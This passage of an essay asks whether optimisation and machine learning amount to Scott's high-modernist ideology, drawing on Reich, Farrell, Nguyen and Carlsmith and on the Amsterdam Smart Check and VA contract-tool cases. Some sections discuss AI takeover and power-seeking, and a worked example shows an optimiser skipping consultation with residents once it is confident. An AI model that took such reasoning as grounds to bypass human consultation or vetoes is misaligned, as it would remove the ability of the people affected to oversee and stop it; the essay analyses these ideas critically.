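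If Kun is right, the ideology belongs to people who appeal to calculation, whatever machinery they use. An essay on longform.social points out that most people who consult a chatbot describe their situation in loose language and treat the reply like a consultant's advice, rather than asking it to compute an optimum. The early mathematicians were trying to get rid of that kind of advice. Although developers use optimisation to train a language model, someone who asks it whether to move house is not optimising anything.

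### The engineer's habit

In *System Error* (2021), Rob Reich, Mehran Sahami and Jeremy Weinstein of Stanford describe an "optimisation mindset" that computer scientists pick up as students. In their courses, students look for the best solution to a well-defined problem, so they get a lot of practice at solving problems but very little at asking whether they are the right ones. One colleague tells students that everything in life is an optimisation problem. An extract from the book in Time, *silicon valley optimization mindset*, opens with Soylent, a powder that a software engineer invented in 2013 because buying and cooking food took too long. This is more or less the cheapest-diet problem, except that the aim is to save time instead of money.

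Reich and his co-authors are less concerned about Soylent, which nobody has to drink, than about products that people can't easily avoid. At Facebook, the aim of bringing people together became a goal of adding users, and in a memo that Farrell also cites, Andrew Bosworth described anything that connected more people more often as "*de facto* good". Reich and his co-authors also describe "success disasters", in which engineers achieve their goal and damage something else. For example, farmers now raise a chicken for slaughter in 35 days instead of 55, which harms the climate and public health.

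The extract's best evidence of high modernism is an account of a dinner. A prominent figure in technology had invited founders, investors and researchers to discuss a new state designed to maximise scientific and technical progress. Reich asked whether it would be a democracy and was told that it would not, because "Democracy is too slow, and it holds science back", and that the state would need a benevolent technocrat. The account shows that some influential people talk this way. But it is a critic's report of one conversation about a hypothetical state, so it is weak evidence of how many do or whether they would act on it.

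Many engineers don't have the optimisation mindset even at work. Kun writes compilers, which translate code into a form a machine can run. Compiler engineers split this job into stages and use rules of thumb, because a full search for the best result would take too long. They do this even though their goals, such as speed and low memory use, are clear and measurable, which ought to make compilers ideal for optimisation in Recht's sense.

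### Finer boxes

In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) are less interested in what engineers think than in how their systems organise people. They say that high modernism and its high-tech successor come from "the same impulse to exert control" but work in quite different ways. The old bureaucracies put everyone into a few broad categories. Netflix has more than two thousand "microcommunities" of viewers, and each film a person watches can move that person from one to another. Because these categories are finer and keep adjusting, they lose much less information than a nineteenth-century register did.

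Decisions made by machine learning are also harder for people to fight. Until the 1970s, American lenders openly used race, sex, marital status and neighbourhood to decide who was creditworthy. Anyone could see on a map which districts the banks avoided, and their residents had an obvious shared grievance. Individual credit scores replaced these crude rules, and some lenders later used machine learning to draw on faint signals such as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. Applicants rejected because of their battery level will probably never learn the reason, and are even less likely to find others rejected for it.

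Farrell and Fourcade's main point is that somebody is still in charge of machine learning systems. A social media company sets its program to maximise the time people spend on the site, then presents the resulting feed as what its users wanted. High modernists told the public that experts knew best, whereas these companies say that the crowd does, even though they still choose the objective themselves.

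This account explains convincingly how firms justify their power, but it is less convincing as evidence of a shared impulse, because a company could do all of this simply to sell advertising. Its scope may also be limited. Janeway (2023), in *High-Tech Modernism*, replies that the argument seems to be about Western market economies and that a Chinese or Russian version would look rather different.

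Ali Alkhatib's paper "To Live in Their Utopia" follows Scott's argument more closely. According to VentureBeat's *center for applied data ethics suggests treating ai like a bureaucracy* (2021), Alkhatib compares a trained model to the German foresters' simplified maps, which summarised the forest and then transformed it. A model builds a simplified picture of the world from its data. Institutions judge people against that picture, and those whose lives fit it worst suffer most. Alkhatib argues that this happens because AI systems "exhort us to live in their utopia".

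Suppose a bank trains a program to spot fraud using the records of customers who mostly have one employer and one address. The program flags a fruit picker who moves every few months, and the bank freezes the account. The picker may start using a relative's address all year round, much as French peasants built houses with fewer windows to lower their tax.

"Utopia" is an exaggeration here, and Alkhatib admits that the framing is deliberately suggestive. The program has learned what the bank's customers are usually like, not what they should be like. Le Corbusier wanted to get rid of crooked streets, but the bank's staff may have nothing against fruit pickers. Most of the harm also comes from freezing accounts. If the bank telephoned customers first, the same program, with the same narrow model of the world, would be a minor nuisance.

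Alkhatib recommends refusing to take part in unjust systems, and asking whether a system shifts power rather than whether it meets a numerical definition of fairness. This advice fits Scott's account of how people resist planners.

### When the score becomes the aim

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has described a process called value capture. A person with rich and rather vague values enters a setting that offers a simple version of them, usually a number, and begins to make decisions by it. For example, someone who takes up walking for health and pleasure might buy a fitness tracker and soon be walking on a sore knee to reach ten thousand steps.

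Value capture differs from the problem with proxies. An official who uses timber revenue as a proxy for a good forest still wants a good forest, and may eventually be disappointed. Someone whose values have been captured wants the number itself, so they would not be disappointed in this way. Le Corbusier's colleagues wanted schools to train satisfied clients, and value capture could produce such clients without any teaching.

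Professional poker may be an example. Researchers simplified the game enough for computers to work out near-optimal play, and professionals began memorising tables of expected values to play the same way. Farrell remarks in Programmable Mutter that the theory optimised the players more than the game. He recommends Nguyen's book *The Score* for a broader account of how this happens.

Poker players choose to play, and many like having a clear target. A dieter may adopt a target weight because vaguer intentions have failed. Value capture is more troubling where people can't opt out of being scored. Tinline mentions employers who give workers a running score to make them compete. A courier who works to raise that score may not value it, and may only need the wages. Nguyen's idea fits best where people would keep trying to raise their score even if they were no longer paid.

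### A gardener over the universe

Scott compares modern states to gardeners, an image he borrows from the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman. A gardener selects a few of the many plants that could grow in a place, arranges and prunes them, and pulls up the rest. Bauman used the image to explain how officials could come to see whole groups of people as weeds.

Scott Alexander, whose review of *Seeing Like a State* mocked the planners' grids, had earlier endorsed control from above himself. In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), he argued that uncontrolled competition rewards anyone willing to sacrifice some other good for power, so that everything people care about is eventually lost. His solution was "to install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values", probably with the help of a superintelligent AI. He acknowledged in the same essay that perfect coordination from above risks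 producing a Stalin.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who later helped write Anthropic's constitution, examined this wish in a series of essays in 2024. He shares the fear that advanced AI could kill everyone, but he worries about where the reasoning leads. If people can't trust nature, competition or any mind unlike their own, the only safe arrangement seems to be total control by someone who shares their values. On this view, the AI systems that people fear and the people who fear them both want to run the universe, and differ only in what they would do with it. He mentions hearing that the planned economy might be "back on the table", as though communism had failed only for lack of better computers.

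In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith argues that two sets of values can agree about almost everything in ordinary life but conflict at the extremes. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible and someone who wants as little suffering as possible will both give to charity. Given unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with blissful minds, while the second might empty it. If small differences matter that much under extreme optimisation, hardly anybody can be trusted with that power. A person might not even trust their own self a year from now, since reading a few more books could change their values.

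Carlsmith takes this as a reason to doubt the whole set-up. People with different values already live together, helped by checks and balances, individual rights and the fact that nobody has the power to redesign everything. He would rather treat AI partly as a balance-of-power problem. But he doesn't think dispersing power is enough, since a world of many powerful machines could still have no place for humans. One reader objected that the underlying argument proves too much, because if sharing the world with beings who have other values were bad in itself, ordinary population growth would be a disaster for everyone already alive.

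The gardener is the closest thing in this debate to true high modernism, because it would redesign everything on the authority of its superior intelligence and nobody could vote it out. But its supporters are driven more by fear than by the planners' faith in progress. Optimisation itself also doesn't require a gardener. Carlsmith points out that an agent has much less reason to seek power if its goals end at a fixed date, or if extra resources soon stop being useful to it. A program that schedules next week's buses meets both conditions.

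### A method without content

Optimisation is usually called neutral because it can serve almost any purpose. Tinline, who is critical of what it has become, observes that a government could set strict limits on inequality and accept the lost efficiency. He compares today's enthusiasts with the American tycoons who used Darwin's theory to justify their fortunes. The theory was sound biology but did not prescribe how to run a business, and others drew quite different political lessons from it.

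Optimisation can favour variety. Suppose spruce and beech have the same average yield, and their yields vary independently from year to year, each with a variance of 1. A forest of spruce alone has a variance of 1, while a forest that is half spruce and half beech has a variance of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. A treasury that wanted a steady income would plant both, just as investors diversify. It would still place no value on the villagers' firewood, but the foresters would have avoided at least one of their mistakes by optimising more carefully.

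Optimisation can also favour deference. Suppose a program must decide whether to clear a market. It estimates a 70 percent chance that clearing would benefit the town by 10 and a 30 percent chance that it would harm the town by 15. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15, or 2.5. Consulting the residents first reduces the value by 1, but if they know whether clearing would be harmful, the program can drop a bad plan. Consultation then has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 1, or 6, so a program that only maximises expected value will consult them.

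However, the program defers only while it is uncertain enough. If it estimates a 98 percent chance that clearing is good, going ahead is worth 9.5 and consulting 8.8, so it goes ahead without consulting. Residents with a legal veto would keep it however confident the program was. Designers can build such a veto into an optimiser as a fixed constraint, but then the respect for it comes from whoever wrote the constraint.

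A subtler weakness of constraints is that their cost is easier to see than their benefit. The methods that find the cheapest plan can usually also calculate how much each constraint adds to the cost. A council that protects its market will learn that this adds £2 million to the cost of the new road, but it will get no matching figure for what the market is worth. The constraint is therefore likely to be challenged when the council next discusses its budget.

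A more radical defence is that everyone optimises all the time. Price (2021), in *is choosing your favorite an optimization problem*, argues that anyone choosing a favourite phone has to combine speed, price and battery life on a single scale of preference, consciously or not. Such a scale is easy to construct for a short list of options. If someone consistently prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, the options can be numbered 3, 2 and 1, and that person always picks the highest number available. In this sense, a farmer who keeps to a grandfather's crop rotation is maximising something, and so is an official who does whatever the village meeting decides.

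Readers of Price's post found exceptions. A person can prefer A to everything else and still have circular preferences among the rest, liking B more than C, C more than D, and D more than B. One reader preferred pineapple to pepperoni, except on pizza, and added that the Golden Rule forbids some actions without ranking the ones it allows.

But if Price is right, the charge that optimisation is an ideology becomes trivial, because it applies equally to the planner and the peasant. Publishers Weekly's *Optimal Illusions* (2023), a review of another book critical of optimisation, complains that the word covers both a shoe retailer's call centre and a scheme to restore bison.

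The farmer's number 3 is a label that somebody attached after watching the farmer choose, so it did not guide the choice. A training objective, by contrast, exists before the program does anything and determines what it will do. The charge that optimisation is an ideology makes sense only if it is about objectives that people write down in advance, particularly narrow ones, or about the authority they claim for the results.

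Explicit objectives also have defenders. One contributor to the same discussion recalled an argument that the importance of decisions about hospital beds is a reason to calculate more carefully, because money for health care is limited and people die when it is wasted. The statistician Andrew Gelman, on whose blog the post appeared, suggested that public bodies should do a formal analysis but remain free to depart from it, as long as they explain why. A sceptical reader predicted that the explanation would always be "the models say...".

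Gelman's proposal seems right for hospital beds, where most people agree on what the beds are for. It gives the calculation some authority, because officials have to justify departing from the number but not following it. Where people disagree about the aim, a council could require officials to explain their decision either way.

### The six marks again

Scott's high modernism can be compared with both the mathematical method of optimisation and the belief that explicit scores should settle public questions, and the two comparisons lead to different conclusions.

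Belief in optimisation involves some confidence that science can design society. The method itself does not, and it does not establish whether a formula describes a town well enough to be useful. Believers are often very confident, but in a process more than a plan. Le Corbusier could draw the finished city, whereas someone who maximises a score often has no idea what the result will look like. Tinline cites the investor Marc Andreessen, whose 2023 manifesto proposed to increase abundance without limit through technology and free markets, and who denied having any utopia in mind.

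Contempt for inherited practice is not part of optimisation either. *Efficiency Is the Enemy* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that optimising means adapting to the past because the data come from the past. Some users do dismiss inherited practice. Janeway writes that people who are sure they are inventing the future tend to see no value in learning how the present came about, and gives the example of Uber and Airbnb, which found that they could not ignore rules that had developed over generations. This attitude sounds more like indifference than the planners' wish to start from zero.

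Optimisation most closely resembles high modernism when its advocates dismiss other people's judgement. This began with Dantzig's impatience with commanders and reappears in the dinner guest's impatience with democracy. Dantzig had a point, since the commanders couldn't have considered all the alternatives. The method itself contributes to this dismissal to some extent, because an objection has no effect until somebody changes the formula.

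Whether an optimiser accepts large losses now for a better future depends on its discount rate, which is how much less it values a benefit for each year of delay. At 5 percent a year, a gain of 100 in twenty years is worth about 36 today, while with no discount it is worth the full 100. The planners Scott describes had to be certain of the future to justify what they did to people in the present, but an optimiser doesn't need certainty if the possible gain is large enough. A one-in-a-million chance of a gain of a billion is worth 1,000 on average, which is one reason why arguments about the fate of the universe can be used to justify almost anything.

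Nothing in optimisation favours order that looks neat from above, and optimal answers are often ugly, as the diet was. Requiring Le Corbusier's right angles would add a constraint to the problem, and adding a constraint can never improve the best achievable score and usually makes it worse.

The last mark, a small number of sharply specified goals, is partly built into machine learning, because an algorithm needs a single score to optimise, though that score can combine many goals. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, defending the practice of tracking one's own life in numbers, said that meaningfulness is "very hard to measure, which makes it very hard to optimize". That describes the difficulty fairly, but it is ideological to conclude that meaning can therefore be left out.

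Optimisation as a method has one of the six marks and leans towards another, which is too little to call it an ideology. The belief in scores has three marks (confidence, the dismissal of other judgement, and few goals), which is enough. It is related to high modernism but lacks the older creed's vision of a finished society. People hold this belief to very different degrees, and using an optimiser doesn't show that someone holds it. There is better evidence in how an official responds when a stallholder with no figures says that the score is wrong. An official who goes to look at the market is using the score as a tool, while one who asks the stallholder to come back with data has probably begun to believe in it.

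## Would freedom from the ideology remove the danger?

The absence of high-modernist ideology from machine learning systems is reassuring only to the extent that the ideology caused the old disasters, and scholars disagree about how much it did. A stallholder who loses a pitch is no better off if the official cleared the market only to save money rather than out of faith in scores.

### What the belief explains

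Scott holds that a full-fledged disaster needs four elements, one of which is the ideology. If he is right, removing it should prevent the worst outcomes, however strong the state and however weak the public. But the ideology would have to be absent from the whole undertaking, and buying software that is free of it doesn't remove it from a ministry that wants to redesign the countryside.

The ideology explains why planners attempted their schemes, but Scott blames the failures on what formal plans leave out, and a plan by someone without the ideology would leave things out too. Without the ideology, there should be fewer grand schemes, but the remaining ones would not necessarily be much better. However, a planner who didn't despise farmers might ask them more questions.

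Even the number of schemes might fall less than hoped, because officials' interests often favoured the same projects as their beliefs. In a hypothetical set of ten schemes, belief alone drove four, the wish for revenue or control alone drove three, and both motives were present in the other three, where either would have been enough. Six of the ten would still go ahead without the belief.

Nobody knows how much ideology and self-interest each contribute to such schemes, but Soviet collectivisation shows how much self-interest could achieve. DeLong quotes Scott's judgement that the collective farms may have produced food badly but served the state well. The farms let the state choose the crops, fix rural wages, take the grain and break the peasants' political strength. A ruler who wanted only those things would not have needed to believe in high modernism to collectivise.

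### Simplification that has to pay

Companies simplify the world without any utopian faith. In his 2010 Cato Unbound essay *The Trouble with the View from Above*, Scott wrote that the profit motive produces even more extreme tunnel vision than that of the German foresters. His one qualification was that, for capitalists, "simplification must pay".

This condition restrains firms. A builder who loses money on identical houses will stop building them, whereas Tanzania's officials kept moving people after the harvests failed. But only losses in its own accounts restrain a firm, and they restrain it much less if its customers can't leave.

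In his replies to critics in Cato Unbound, Scott says the early Malay states began as bands of pirates who seized a narrow point on a river or strait and robbed passing traders. Their leaders learned to take less, because merchants would otherwise find another route or stop coming. Scott thinks large firms resemble these pirates in some ways, though he grants that firms produce useful things and often fail to get a monopoly. They lobby, collude and go to court to turn uncertain profits into guaranteed ones. Where they succeed, the people who deal with them have no alternative. People who apply for welfare are usually in that position from the start.

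Scott's critics had pointed out that markets standardise by their nature, often with great gains in wealth and freedom. He agreed, and suggested judging standardisation by how coercive it is. He put the Dutch colonists in Batavia, on Java, at the coercive extreme. They classed certain people as "Chinese", though these people did not call themselves that, and gave them their own zone, courts, schools, police and headmen. After about sixty years the invented category had become a real identity. He put language at the other extreme, because it is highly standardised but academies mostly fail to control it and any speaker can change it.

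Scott's essay also gives a case in which officials' simplification helps ordinary people. Residents of Durham, Connecticut, call a road the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Both names work well until someone is bleeding after a crash and the dispatcher needs to know which of several Durham Roads to send an ambulance to. The state's name for the road, Route 77, avoids this confusion and could save that person's life.

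By this standard, a program that sorts people can be as coercive as the Dutch administration without sharing its obsession with classification. How coercive it is depends on whether anything compulsory follows from the category and whether the people in it can change it.

### What nobody at the centre knows

DeLong argues instead that the main flaw of communism and similar schemes was that they concentrated knowledge and authority at the centre, when the people on the spot knew what to do. He traces this argument to the Austrian economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, who debated it with socialists before the Second World War.

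Their opponents, led by the economist Oskar Lange, said that a planning board could copy how a market sets prices and correct the market's faults. Hayek answered that such a board could never give local managers both the freedom and the incentive to use what only they knew. He called the idea of a planner with a complete inventory of one plant's materials and tools "a somewhat comic fiction".

On this account, a planner with no ideology would fail in much the same way as Lenin. Machine learning gives Lange's side a better case than it had in the 1930s, because a ministry can now collect and interpret far more information. But it doesn't remove the problem of incentives. A farmer who expects the ministry to take more after a good harvest has a reason to under-report it, and a better model trained on those reports would still learn the understated figures.

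DeLong also quotes Scott on cost, rather than taste, as a cause of uniformity. A prison saves money by giving every inmate the same uniform, and a planning office does so by using one design everywhere, since each exception takes staff time. Machine learning could help a good deal here. If a program can adapt a housing plan to 500 sites almost as cheaply as it can copy one, officials lose a strong reason to make the sites alike. That benefit would come from cheap computation, so even a committed high modernist could enjoy it.

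The two explanations fit together fairly well. Ideology helps explain why planners didn't ask the farmers, and the Austrian argument explains why asking them would not have been enough.

### Tanzania without high modernism

The political scientist Leander Schneider's article "High on Modernity?" disputes the role that Scott gave to high modernism in the failure of Tanzania's planned villages, one of Scott's main cases. According to the synopsis at the bookseller Blackwell's, Schneider's 2014 book *Government of Development* argues that what officials did went far beyond their own narrow interests. The book examines the ideas and routines that authorised them to direct peasants' lives, by force if necessary. In a comment reprinted by AbeBooks, Scott placed it above every other study of the resettlement.

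In *Self reliance and the state*, Lal (2014) criticises accounts that trace the failure in Tanzania to something generic about modern states that pursue development. Lal connects these accounts with a growing suspicion of the national state and of development as an aim. If the causes were particular to Tanzania, a machine's lack of a general ideology is weak evidence about whether a similar scheme would go wrong elsewhere.

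Nyerere's reasons for resettlement were largely practical. *The village in Mwalimu Nyerere's thought*, in Pambazuka News, denies that he had a romantic attachment to the village and says he often justified resettlement as a way to provide health care, education and water. In a passage that DeLong quotes, Nyerere argued that the country could never run electricity to every isolated homestead.

A program with no beliefs might well reach the same conclusion. If its objective were to supply clinics and pipes at the lowest cost per person, it would tend to recommend grouping scattered households together. It might choose better sites than the officials did. But many people didn't want to move, and the program would take their refusal into account only if somebody had designed it to. The government would still decide whether to use force.

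Scott's critics have not shown that ideology was unimportant. It probably had the most influence on how large the schemes became and how long officials persisted with them, since officials who believed in a scheme could dismiss a bad harvest. It had less influence on the kind of mistake they made. Two recent cases show what can happen when institutions set the aim and use a system that has no ideology.

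### Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Caseworkers were making that choice, and more than half of the investigations that followed found nothing wrong. Investigators could demand bank records or visit people's homes. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that Amsterdam hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

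The model considered 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, but not gender, nationality or age. Its designers chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Journalists who tested the model write in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice. The city admitted that the label was partly subjective.

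In its first test, the model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently, though the direction of the bias depended on the measure.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of those flagged who did not need investigation | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group that the model wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |

A flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. But the model flagged so many more non-Dutch applicants that a larger share of them faced a needless investigation. The city wanted to spread that burden evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged. It weighted the training cases differently by nationality, and the gap nearly closed.

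In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding the right ones. The bias had also reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22 percent more often than men. The extra flags probably came from a threshold set too low for real applicants, which the city could have corrected easily. Lighthouse Reports found no such simple explanation for the new bias.

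The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte had approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, had not. The city dropped age and several other variables in response to the council's objections. In March 2022 the council still asked the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone was disproportionate.

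Arithmetic supports the council's worry. In 1,000 applications, 30 would be fraudulent. A program that caught 24 of those and wrongly flagged a tenth of the honest applicants would flag 121 people, of whom 97, or four in five, would be honest. Smart Check also looked for serious errors other than fraud, so its real proportions would differ.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city went back to its caseworkers, who, by the city's own analysis, also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city has been less candid in its public register of algorithms, where the entry *Researchworthiness*, last updated in September 2025, still lists among the model's advantages that it judges applications better than staff do.

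There was little high modernism in the model or at city hall. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, contrasted the city's wish to "see if it was going to work" with the attitude that a project must work whatever happens. Officials did show a trace of the ideology in how they treated objections. De Koning thought there was "too much emotion" in the Participation Council, and the digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart accused the city of believing it could engineer fairness.

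The stronger influence was suspicion of people on welfare, which was much older than the program. In 1984 a welfare office cut off Albine Grumböck, a single mother, after a neighbour who worked there secretly recorded visits from a male friend. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build a program to find people who were entitled to help but had not applied. Such a program could use much the same method, so the city alone chose which one to build.

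### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, decided what it wanted before it had the tool. In February 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), a blog's account of a later inspector general's review, reports that on 21 February officials had under 11 hours to review and report on 1,049 contract actions. In early March, the VA's *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025) announced cancellations worth about $1.8 billion.

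Sahil Lavingia arrived on 17 March. He was a software engineer for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office then run by Elon Musk, and had no experience in health care or government. ProPublica (2025), an investigative news organisation, reports that he finished the first version of the tool on his second day. The tool prompted a language model to label each contract "munchable" unless it directly supported patient care.

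The model processed only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words, and had no specific information about how the department worked. It valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable". One was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model had failed to extract any information about that contract, and its output gave the lack of evidence that the contract was essential as a reason for cutting it.

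According to ProPublica's analysis, the only clarifications to the instructions that responded to past mistakes dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought one of them probably followed a colleague's complaint that the tool was "not being aggressive enough". A system corrected in only one direction will drift that way even if it has no leaning of its own, and here the zeal came from the people giving the instructions.

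Lavingia blamed lack of time and old models, and said he would never recommend that anyone simply follow the program's output. He and the department said staff reviewed every contract before cancelling it. That review was probably a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because before Lavingia arrived, some employees had only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited their justifications to 255 characters.

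ProPublica also reported that hospital staff had warned that cancellations threatened the registries that track cancer treatment. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked for an investigation in a letter published by the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2025). Their staff had examined more than 650 cancelled contracts and concluded that most provided services to veterans or supported critical operations. The department denied that the cuts would harm anyone's care.

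The VA's inspector general reviewed 2,210 contract actions and reported in September 2026 that the department had terminated 435 of them, worth about $1.1 billion, and had reinstated or never terminated the other 1,775 (Mordowanec, 2026, *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*). The department had originally reported a total of $120.9 billion (Oliverio, 2026, *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*). One list sent to Congress included about 1,300 orders that had reached their normal end, including orders for prosthetics and wheelchair ramps. An official told the inspectors that DOGE's representatives wanted credit for any contract that ended.

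These figures cover the whole campaign, so they don't show how many contracts ended because of the tool. ProPublica identified at least two dozen cancelled contracts on the tool's list, including one to maintain a gene sequencing machine used in cancer research. Heckman (2026) reports in *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* that the inspectors also found contracting officers had generally followed the rules for ending contracts, even though some staff had only hours to do hundreds of reviews.

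DOGE resembled high modernism in some of its methods, particularly in its contempt for what insiders knew, but its aim was different. The law professor Cary Coglianese saw in the tool's instructions an assumption that contracts are almost inherently wasteful. That is a belief about government spending, not a plan for a new society, and planners who hold it can do damage without such a plan.

### Who can stop it

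A system without zeal does have one advantage. It is much easier to stop or correct than the Tanzanian officials were, because nobody has to persuade it. Groot Wassink ended Smart Check with a single decision, and Lavingia could have quickly added a line telling his tool to spare safety equipment.

The people in charge of the system get most of this advantage. The Participation Council asked Amsterdam to stop in March 2022, and the city stopped 20 months later, after running the pilot on real applicants. Members of Congress spent months asking the VA for an accurate list of cancelled contracts, and it made little difference to them how easily someone could have edited the tool.

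A machine learning system that lacks zeal also lacks reluctance. DeLong quotes Scott's view that the Tanzanian campaign did less harm than it might have because the state was weak and peasants fled, smuggled and dragged their feet. Tired or doubtful officials can also slow a bad plan. Lavingia said that nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in 30 days, and that it was hardly possible even with code. Without the tool, the deadline might have forced the department to review fewer contracts or ask for more time.

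Believers can also have second thoughts for reasons that a program lacks. Scott's planners mostly meant well, so seeing hungry villagers could in principle have changed their minds, though it seldom did. A program that scores plans by the number of households moved would change course only if it were given a new objective.

The ease of stopping a system would protect more people if those affected by it could stop it. Amsterdam could have given the Participation Council the power to suspend Smart Check, and the project would then have ended before the pilot. But the city would have missed the bias of its own caseworkers, which it discovered only while testing the model.
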